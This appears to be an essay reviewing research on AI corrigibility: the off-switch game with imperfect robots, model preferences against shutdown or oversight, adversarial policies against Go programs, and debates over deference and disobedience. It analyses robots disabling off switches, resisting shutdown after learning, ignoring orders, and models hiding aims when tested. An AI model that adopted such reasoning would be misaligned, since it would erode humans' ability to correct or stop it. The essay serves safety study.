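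In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence differs from what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. Because it is a ratio, it leaves out how large the errors are. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost always does what it is trying to do. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the paper's experiments, and that none of the experiments supports predictions about superintelligent systems.

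A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses the same move is easy to beat. An optimal agent may therefore act differently from one attempt to the next.

In one reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's five authors, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the research. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model with little bias is much safer, because any wrong goal it pursues will differ from one attempt to the next. Trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and Sohl-Dickstein trusts them more than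 thought experiments.

In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the link between error-incoherence and longer tasks as their most robust finding, and call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent". They present the results as only "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes that models do not hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome people do not want, so its failures would count as bias. But this is true only if the measurements include situations in which the model acts on its hidden aim. If it behaves well whenever anyone tests it, the tests will record only its accidental mistakes, and its error will look random.

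Random behaviour can also hide a slight preference for the wrong action, in which case reducing the randomness makes the agent worse. For example, a noisily rational agent might value disabling its off switch 0.1 more than leaving it alone. At temperature 1 it disables the switch 52.5 percent of the time, which looks like indecision. If developers make the agent more reliable and its temperature falls to 0.01, it disables the switch 99.995 percent of the time. A majority vote over enough attempts would also nearly always favour disabling it.

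Some real answers look just as undecided. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this atypical example because its answers varied unusually widely. If the model were noisily rational, such answers would mean the margin between the options was small compared with the temperature, but they would not show which option a less noisy version would choose.

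### Do models trade things off consistently?

An agent can make noisy choices and still have stable preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) looked for such preferences in eight models by having them play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought an imaginary penalty with a severity from 0 to 10: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted abilities or reduced computing power. A sixth version had no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model free time.

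If a model dislikes a penalty, it should take the three points while the penalty is mild and give them up once it becomes severe enough. Mikaelson and colleagues ran each model 50 times at every level of severity. With eight models and six versions of the game, they had 48 cases to classify:

| Response as the stakes rise | Cases |
|---|---|
| Smooth, large change | 1 |
| Clear change, usually a sudden switch | 4 |
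| Weak or irregular change | 17 |
| No meaningful trade-off | 26 |

They counted only the first five cases, about 10 percent, as meaningfully coherent. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no chance of deletion but gave them up as soon as there was any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only once the chance reached about 50 percent. Each pattern could be rational, but the two models would have to value their survival very differently.

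The 10 percent figure probably understates how consistent the models were. The prompt gave them the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chose 3 was following its instructions. In 14 of the 26 cases without a trade-off, the model's choices did not vary at all with severity, which is how an agent that cares only about points would behave.

Ordinary noise can also lower a response's classification. To count as smooth or as a clear switch, a response must never reverse direction from one severity level to the next. With 50 runs per level, chance can easily shift the observed share of choices by 7 percentage points in either direction, so a noisily rational agent with stable preferences would often fail this test. GPT-4o's response to restricted abilities was classified as "weak" even though its choices shifted by 90 percentage points over the range of severities.

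A second experiment found inconsistencies that are harder to attribute to noise. Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that they were playing the final round, so penalties could not affect later scores. If GPT-4o had avoided oversight to protect its future score, it should have become less averse to it. Instead, it became more averse, giving up the three points half the time at a severity of 3.8 rather than 7.3. GPT-5's aversion to restricted abilities, by contrast, weakened and was no longer statistically detectable, as one would expect if it had been protecting its future score. This experiment used only ten runs per level, and the penalties in both experiments were imaginary, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would act if the consequences were real.

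### Mistakes that an opponent can find

All these tests measure errors in situations that researchers chose, but an opponent can search for the situations in which a system does worst. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against that copy.

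The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

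This error is systematic, so it does not average out over more games. It persisted through an enormous amount of practice because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and neither side had exploited the weakness. KataGo's near-perfect record against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how it would perform against someone who knew about the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against them. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on surrounding a ring of stones. Go should be an easy game to defend, since its rules never change and every program learns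 it by playing against an opponent who is trying to win.

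## The off-switch game when the robot chooses imperfectly

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that has a reason to leave the switch alone. It aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. Their proof assumes that the robot always makes its best move, but the game is simple enough to work out what happens when the robot sometimes does not.

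### The game and the theorem

The robot has a plan that would give the human a utility of U. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and the human then either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

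| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value according to the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan with utility U. An optimal robot waits whenever Δ is positive.

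The main theorem concerns a rational human, who allows the plan if U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Acting at once always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either, and Δ cannot be negative. If the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad, Δ is positive and waiting is the only optimal move, even if the robot is almost certain that the plan is good.

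Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this result to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. It shows that an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses. In the game, the human's decision is free information about whether U is above or below zero, and it is useful only because it depends on U. If the switch went off at random, it would stop good plans as often as bad ones, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

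Later work on the game mostly kept the assumption of an optimal robot. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, but still calculated only the robot's best action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even optimal play by both sides does not always lead to deference. In one example, the robot should sometimes bypass a rational human because each has information the other lacks.

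### How often an imperfect robot bypasses the human

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability x and −10 otherwise, and the human is rational. Waiting is worth 10x, because the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. Acting at once is worth 10x − 10(1 − x), or 10(2x − 1). The margin in favour of waiting is the difference:

margin = 10x − 10(2x − 1) = 10(1 − x)

At x = 0.6, waiting is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2, so the margin is 4. An optimal robot always waits, but a noisily rational robot at temperature 1 bypasses the human about 1.8 percent of the time. Over 100 independent rounds, it has about an 84 percent chance of bypassing the human at least once.

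At x = 0.98, waiting is worth 9.8 and acting at once is worth 9.6. An optimal robot still always waits, but the noisily rational robot now bypasses the human about 45 percent of the time. A robot that is 0.2-optimal may bypass the human every time.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Margin | Rounds in which the robot bypasses the human | Rounds in which it does so with a bad plan |
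|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 45.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.98 | 0.01 | 49.8% | 0.05% |

These percentages are for temperature 1 and exclude the robot's option of switching itself off, which would barely change them. That option matters more when the plan is probably bad. At x = 0.3, waiting is worth 3, switching off is worth 0 and acting at once is worth −4. The noisily rational robot switches itself off needlessly 4.7 percent of the time, but acts at once, bypassing the human, less than 0.1 percent of the time.

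The theorem shows that the robot has an incentive to wait for every x below 1. But how reliably an imperfect robot waits depends on the size of that incentive, which shrinks as the robot grows more confident. At x = 1 the incentive is zero, so even an optimal robot may or may not wait.

The same limitation applies to arguments that AI systems will resist control. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal generally gains if people become less likely to override it, but concedes that without knowing the size of this gain, we can identify an incentive but can't predict what the agent will do.

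The robot's incentive to ask first also shrinks under more realistic beliefs. In one of Neth's examples, a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. If it thinks her utility could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If it thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking has 40 and asking first has only 40.5. At temperature 1, the robot would book without asking 0.03 percent of the time in the first case and 38 percent in the second.

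Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the incentive for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. The incentive fell towards zero as the robot became more certain, and fell steeply as the plan's expected utility rose. With a standard deviation of 5, the incentive is 2.0 if the plan's expected utility is 0, 0.42 if it is 5, and 0.04 if it is 10. In the last case, the robot is 97.7 percent sure that the plan is good. With the same confidence, the incentive would be 0.23 in the ±10 example, because a bad plan there always does serious harm.

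### How much harm the bypassing does

At x = 0.98, the robot bypasses the human 45 percent of the time, but nearly all the plans it carries out this way are good. A bad plan goes ahead without the human's approval in only 0.9 percent of rounds. At temperature 1, this figure peaks at 2.8 percent when x is about 0.87, then falls as x increases further, because bad plans become rare faster than bypassing becomes common.

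Waiting is better than acting only because the human would stop bad plans, so the margin between the two options equals the probability the robot assigns to the plan being bad, multiplied by the average harm it expects a bad plan to do. A small margin means the robot expects little harm for the human to prevent. If its beliefs are accurate, errors at small margins do little harm on average.

Some researchers would therefore accept a robot that does not always ask. The Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up each mug, which would make it safe but practically useless. A commenter on the post prefers a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty matches its actual chance of being wrong. The post also points out that acting without asking differs from ignoring an order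 to shut down, although the off-switch game treats both as bypassing the human.

This defence is weakest when the robot is wrong about the plan, which is also when people most need an off switch. The margin depends on the harm the robot expects rather than the harm the plan actually does. Suppose the robot is 98 percent sure that each plan is good, but only 60 percent of them are. It still bypasses the human in 45 percent of rounds, and a bad plan now goes ahead in 18 percent of all rounds.

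Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the robot's action is irreversible. In the game, a robot that recognises such a danger has a strong incentive to wait. If it assigns a 2 percent chance to a loss of 1,000, the margin in favour of waiting is 20, and at temperature 1 it acts without asking in about two of every billion rounds. Random errors in choice are therefore a serious threat mainly when the robot's choices are very noisy, or when it also underestimates the danger.

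### Asking and obeying

In the original game, the human's decision takes effect automatically. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* uses a version in which the robot must still choose to shut down after the human tells it to, so an imperfect robot can also err at that step.

The robot's second choice, whether to obey, has a much wider margin. A rational human orders a shutdown only when the plan is worth −10. Obeying is worth 0, so it beats carrying out the plan by 10, however confident the robot was before it asked. At temperature 1, the robot disobeys about once in 22,000 orders. At x = 0.98, it therefore often fails to ask, but almost always obeys once it has asked. A human who can step in without waiting to be asked depends only on the robot's choice to obey.

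A robot may also foresee its own mistakes. Suppose it expects that, with probability e, it will do the opposite of what the human decides. The value of asking then falls from 10x to 10(x − e), and the margin becomes 10(1 − x − e). At x = 0.98, a robot that expects to do the opposite more than 2 percent of the time does better by not asking, so it would bypass the human even if it chose perfectly whether to ask.

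Neth makes a more general argument of this kind. Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, but a sensible robot would know that its updating might go wrong. If it gives any probability to such an error, it should refuse free information in some situations. Neth adds that both exact and approximate updating are NP-hard in general, so more computing power may not help enough. But a switch that carries out the human's decision automatically reduces this problem, because the decision takes effect even if the robot misinterprets it.

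The human's veto does protect against bad planning. If the robot proposes a bad plan but still waits, a rational human rejects it, and the only loss is the missed chance at a better plan. In part of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) assume that the robot always finds the best plan to propose, which they admit is unrealistic. That assumption matters less for safety than the assumption that the robot chooses correctly whether to wait.

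### An experiment with limited computation

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports one direct test of the game with an imperfect robot. The robot first learns about the human's tastes from 30 comparisons between options, some of which the human gets wrong. Working out exactly what these comparisons imply takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried four approximations. The one that needs the least computation produces a single best estimate of the human's utility function, with no measure of uncertainty. The other three produce a range of possible utility functions with probabilities attached. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations and recorded how often each robot acted, waited or did nothing.

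The robot with a single estimate never waited. It treated its estimate as certain and knew that the human sometimes made mistakes, so it expected that asking could only make the outcome worse. The other three robots did wait, and they differed only slightly in how often they chose each move. The method that needed the most computation came closest to optimal decisions. The researchers concluded that a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none.

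This is encouraging because it suggests that a robot can defer to people without having perfect beliefs. But the robots may have made different choices in individual simulations and still reached similar totals. The experiment also limited only how well the robot worked out its beliefs. The robot always took the best action given those beliefs, so the results do not show what happens when a robot chooses noisily. Benavoli and colleagues present the same experiment in their later paper.

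### Whether more capable robots choose less noisily

One reply to the calculations above is that noise will fall as robots become more capable. At x = 0.98, for example, a noisily rational robot with a temperature of about 0.03 would bypass the human only about once in a thousand rounds.

But more capable robots are also likely to know more about what people want, which narrows the margin. If a robot's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.98, its temperature must fall from 1 to 0.05 to keep the bypass rate at 1.8 percent. The robot becomes more reliable at waiting only if its temperature falls by a larger factor than its doubt, and the game doesn't determine whether that happens.

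Narrow margins are also hard to learn from experience. Suppose a robot repeatedly tries both waiting and acting, then compares the average results. It needs about 30 trials of each at x = 0.6, and about 980 of each at x = 0.98, before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If trials use a lot of time or resources, the robot may reasonably stop before it has learned that waiting is slightly better.

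*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies robots that learn when to defer. At each step the robot either acts or asks, and at the same time a simulated human either trusts it or oversees it. If the robot asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the robot's action or shut the robot down. The two share a reward and learn by trial and error, starting from nearly random choices.

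In one experiment, a robot had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. When oversight took effect, the program chose a random move that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 for each violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two players' intervention rates fell from about 50 percent to 28 percent.

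Noise can therefore fall with practice, at least where mistakes are heavily penalized. In this experiment, the penalty for a violation was 250 times the combined penalty for asking and overseeing, so the margin was wide near the lava. Overman and Bayati also measured performance by having each player always take the action it considered most likely to be right, which removes much of the remaining noise. The zero therefore does not show how often the robot would enter the lava if it sampled its actions from its learned probabilities.

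Their theory has a similar gap. Learning methods of this kind typically reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone. When the players share a reward, the robot's failure to ask lowers the human's expected reward by at most ε. But if asking would raise that reward by less than ε, the robot may never ask.

### Errors that follow a different pattern

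Real robots may not be noisily rational. Wängberg and colleagues objected that noisy rationality is often an unnatural assumption even for humans. Other researchers have modelled human error differently, and we can apply their models to the robot.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses two models of imperfect choice. In one, the agent perceives each option's value with normally distributed noise. In the other, the agent cannot tell apart options whose values are too close. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, models a human who usually chooses correctly but occasionally picks an action at random.

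| How the robot errs | Bypass rate at x = 0.6 (margin 4) | Bypass rate at x = 0.98 (margin 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, temperature 1 | 1.8% | 45% |
| Normal noise with standard deviation 1 on each option | 0.2% | 44% |
| Tosses a coin if two options are less than 0.5 apart | 0% | 50% |
| Picks one of the three moves at random 1% of the time | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2-optimal, worst case | 5% | 100% |

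In four of the five models, a confident robot does not wait reliably. The models differ much more when margins are wide, with estimates ranging from 0 to 5 percent. The exception is the robot that occasionally picks at random. Its errors do not depend on how harmful they would be, so a wider margin does not make it safer. A software fault that triggers the wrong command might produce errors of this kind.

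How often the robot bypasses the human can also depend on how many ways it has to do so. The game combines these into a single move, but a real robot might disable the switch, block the signal or act too quickly for the human to respond. If a noisily rational robot at x = 0.6 has ten equally good ways to bypass the human and one way to wait, it bypasses the human 15 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when it has only one way to do so. The margin is 4 in both cases, so an optimal robot would always wait.

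### Safeguards outside the robot

Designers can also stop relying on the robot's incentive to defer and build a switch that works whatever the robot chooses. Overman and Bayati want to study what makes a robot defer voluntarily, so in their game the human cannot override a robot that has decided to act.

Carey compares the two approaches in a game where the robot has a 10 percent chance of a programming error that makes it mistake a large loss for a large gain. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order, the faulty version ignores the order, and the human's expected utility is negative whatever instructions the human gives. If designers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can get an expected utility of 0.9. Carey argues for designs that rely on only one small, verified module working correctly, since no one can be sure that all of a robot's beliefs and goals are free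 of errors.

A hard-coded switch fails if the robot can avoid it. In another version of Carey's game, the faulty robot disobeys no order but takes a route on which the human never gets to order a shutdown, and the human's expected utility is negative again.

An imperfect safeguard can weaken the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose a lock blocks a fraction q of the robot's attempts to bypass the human and sends the plan to the human instead. A blocked attempt leaves the robot no worse off than waiting, because the human decides in both cases. If the robot knows this, its margin in favor of waiting falls to 10(1 − x)(1 − q).

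Without a lock, a noisily rational robot at x = 0.6 and temperature 1 bypasses the human in 1.8 percent of rounds. A lock that works half the time reduces the margin from 4 to 2. The robot then attempts a bypass in 11.9 percent of rounds and succeeds in 6 percent, so the lock increases successful bypasses. With a lock that works 99 percent of the time, the robot attempts a bypass in nearly half of all rounds and succeeds in 0.5 percent. That is less than a fourfold reduction compared with having no lock.

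Penalizing the robot for each attempt to bypass the human corrects this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension of their game. If the penalty is 5 per attempt, the margin with the better lock rises to 5.04, and the robot bypasses the human in only about 0.006 percent of rounds. The penalty works almost as well if it applies only to attempts that the lock blocks, so nobody needs to detect the successful ones.

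## The off-switch game when beliefs are wrong or the human errs

A robot that always makes its best move may still bypass the human, because the theorem in favour of waiting also assumes that the human judges the plan correctly and that the robot's beliefs about the plan are accurate. If either assumption fails, the margin in favour of waiting can become negative, and a robot that chooses its best move more reliably is then more likely to bypass the human.

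### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be reckless, because the car already knows what it should do and the toddler pressing the switch would be almost no evidence that the car was driving badly.

To model less extreme cases, they assumed a noisily rational human, who mostly errs when little is at stake. At a temperature of 3.4, such a human misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 5 percent of the time, and a plan worth 1 or −1 about 43 percent of the time. For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's utility U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the incentive to wait:

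Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a human decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the utility that corrections would lose if they were unrelated to the plan's utility. The first term is the benefit the robot gets because they are related to it. This benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its utility rises. If the human stops better plans more often than worse ones, the first term is negative and the robot should never wait.

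*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models human error as normally distributed noise added to the human's judgement. This lets us calculate how accurate the human must be for the robot to wait for their decision. Suppose the robot expects a plan to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 5. It should wait if the noise has a standard deviation below about 4.4. A more confident robot, with a standard deviation of 2, should wait only if the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.8.

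For any beliefs and any pattern of human error, Wängberg and colleagues proved that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain from a good plan, the average loss from a bad one, and the human's chances of judging correctly in each case. It follows that waiting is better than acting at once if

P(bad) × P(human stops it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it, if good) × average gain.

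In other words, the harm that the human can be expected to prevent must exceed the good that they can be expected to block.

Take again the plan that is worth +10 with probability x and −10 otherwise, and suppose the human misjudges it with probability p. Waiting is worth 10x(1 − p) − 10(1 − x)p, which simplifies to 10(x − p). Acting at once is still worth 10(2x − 1), so

margin = 10(1 − x − p).

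When x is above one half, an optimal robot therefore waits only if p is at most 1 − x, which is its own chance of being wrong. With a human who errs 5 percent of the time, the results are:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Margin | Optimal robot | Bypass rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 | Waits | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 | Waits | 38% |
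| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Indifferent | 50% |
| 0.98 | 9.3 | 9.6 | −0.3 | Acts at once | 57% |

This comparison of error rates works only because a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good. Suppose instead that the plan has a 98 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000. Acting at once is then worth −10.2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 8.3. The robot should wait, even though the human errs more often than the robot would by assuming the plan is good.

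Wängberg and colleagues model an erring human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic, and add that the robot in this model never learns what the human prefers. The lack of realism does not affect the formula, because the human has only two moves and any pattern of error can be described by how often they choose the wrong one.

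In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot learns from the human's choices between pairs of options. The paper proves that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility should never wait for a human who sometimes errs. Even an uncertain robot should not always wait, because the human may be too unreliable.

People can also look unreliable when they have made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person choosing between two options that they cannot compare. The person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will treat the reversal as an error. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually require people to pick the better of two answers, so their data may contain many such reversals. Benavoli and colleagues recommend preference models that allow for options a person cannot rank.

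### Overconfident robots

A robot can also be wrong about its own reliability. Suppose the earlier robot, which is 98 percent sure of each plan when only 60 percent are good, faces a human who errs 5 percent of the time. The robot expects 9.6 from acting and 9.3 from waiting, so it acts. It actually gets 2 on average, whereas waiting would have given 5.5. Bad plans go ahead in 40 percent of rounds, compared with 2 percent if it had waited.

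Random errors in choice improve the outcome here. A noisily rational robot with the same beliefs and a temperature of 1 waits 43 percent of the time, so it gets about 3.5 on average. Reducing its noise without correcting its beliefs would lower its average payoff.

A robot can ignore a human who almost never errs, as the faulty robot in Carey's game does. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Shutting down is worth 0. A programming error, which affects one robot in ten, reverses a sign in the reward function, so the faulty robot believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both values are above 0, nothing it could learn from the human would give it a reason to shut down. If the human tells it to shut down, it can only conclude that the order was random, even though it knows the human gives random orders less than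 1 percent of the time.

The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of games. These losses average 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 the human can gain when everything goes well. Noise offers little protection because, given its initial beliefs, the robot expects 28 more from ignoring the order than from obeying it. At temperature 1, it would almost never obey by accident.

Carey's result is consistent with the theorems about deference, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. A designer could try to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey points out that exact reasoning about every possible world and goal is intractable. A real system would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, concluded that nobody had yet devised an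 algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across a plausible range of simple examples.

### Learning first and deferring never

*The problem of 'fully updated deference'*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how even a robot that is uncertain about its goal and reasons well may prefer to resolve its uncertainty before anyone can switch it off. The robot defers because people know something about its goal that it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has this reason to defer.

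Suppose a robot considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. If it pursues the right goal, it achieves 10, and if it pursues either of the others, it achieves nothing. People pursuing the right goal without the robot would achieve 5. The robot's options are then worth:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the three goals now | 3.3 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the task to people | 5 |
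| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | Nearly 10 |

The off-switch game omits the third option, without which the robot would accept shutdown. Adding that option gives the robot a margin of almost 5 in favour of resisting. Delay narrows the margin slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the third option is still worth 8.2 if learning takes 20 steps, and it remains better than shutdown for up to 68 steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide whether to go ahead.

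Resisting shutdown would do little harm if the right goal were among the three. The danger is that all three are wrong, in which case people would have good reason to shut the robot down, but it would treat their opposition only as evidence about which of the three to pursue. A robot that can foresee what it will conclude also has a reason to resist from the start.

Making the robot believe that it cannot learn any more from people would not fix this. The robot defers only because it expects people to act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn about that goal by watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing about the goal, the robot would have no reason to defer. The essay adds that a robot with no prospect of learning more maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. It then has the same reason to resist shutdown as a robot with a fixed goal.

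Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, disputed this argument with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that staying on to observe people is itself a plan, so the robot should ask permission for that too unless it is certain that doing so is harmless. He also argued that a robot could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the right one a probability of zero. If the robot's goal ended up slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

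Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops learning when it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it would give up to get it, even if it is still uncertain. He also believes that every learning rule anyone can currently state would lead the robot to a goal very far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

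Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model, and a single programming mistake is enough to produce it. The example with a plan worth +10 or −10 also supports Yudkowsky's point about certainty, because if the human errs 5 percent of the time, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 95 percent confident of the plan's value. Russell's reply is strongest for a robot that starts with a very broad range of possible goals and learns from people in a roughly correct way. Neither side showed whether designers can build such a robot.

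### When ignoring the human is right

Some disobedience is desirable. If the robot's 98 percent confidence is justified and the human errs 5 percent of the time, acting at once is better for the human by 0.3. A robot is well calibrated if 98 percent of the plans it considers 98 percent likely to be good are in fact good. Defenders of assistance games argue that a well-calibrated robot is right to ignore a human with poor judgment, as the car is right to ignore the toddler. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw.

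Designers could make the robot wait more often by programming it to be less confident than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but eventually makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

However, a robot can lose far more by acting when it should have waited than by waiting when it should have acted. If the human errs 5 percent of the time and the plan is worth +10 or −10, the first mistake loses up to 9.5 on average and the second at most 0.5. Slight miscalibration does little harm, since a robot that acts when the true chance of a good plan is 94 percent loses only 0.1. But a designer who suspects that the robot may be badly overconfident has good reason to make it wait more often than it would by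 its own calculations.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by studying a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants. If its model of the human is correct, the optimal inferring robot never does worse in expectation than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and a noisily rational human, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more from its independence.

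These advantages depend on the robot's model. In the simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot that knew about too few of these features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, if a household robot's model leaves out noise, its owner's repeated orders not to vacuum at night fit none of the preferences it can represent, so it may treat them as mistakes. A simulated robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

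They also found that a cruder method of inference can be safer than the optimal one. The optimal robot averages over all the goals the human might have, and its actions can change if it misjudges how rational the human is. A simpler robot picks the single goal that would make the human's orders most probable. If the human is noisily rational, this robot takes the same actions no matter how rational it assumes the human is. It also obeys the human's first order whenever any possible goal would justify that order, so it is at least as obedient at the start as any other robot that infers the human's goal.

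This is compatible with *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, even though the robot with a single best estimate was the one that never waited there. The two robots face different choices. The robot in the off-switch game must decide whether to ask for a decision, and if it treats its estimate as certain, it expects no benefit from asking. The robot that Milli and colleagues studied has already received the order and uses it to form its estimate.

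The simpler robot should follow nearly every first order, so a low rate of agreement is a sign that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues tested for this by having their robot obey the first ten orders while checking how often its own inference would have led it to do the same. If the rate was too low, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

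Carey objects that the test can miss other errors. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it means to do either. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, concludes that it predicts the human perfectly, and then starts performing the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores every order to shut down. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

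### Many rounds and costly questions

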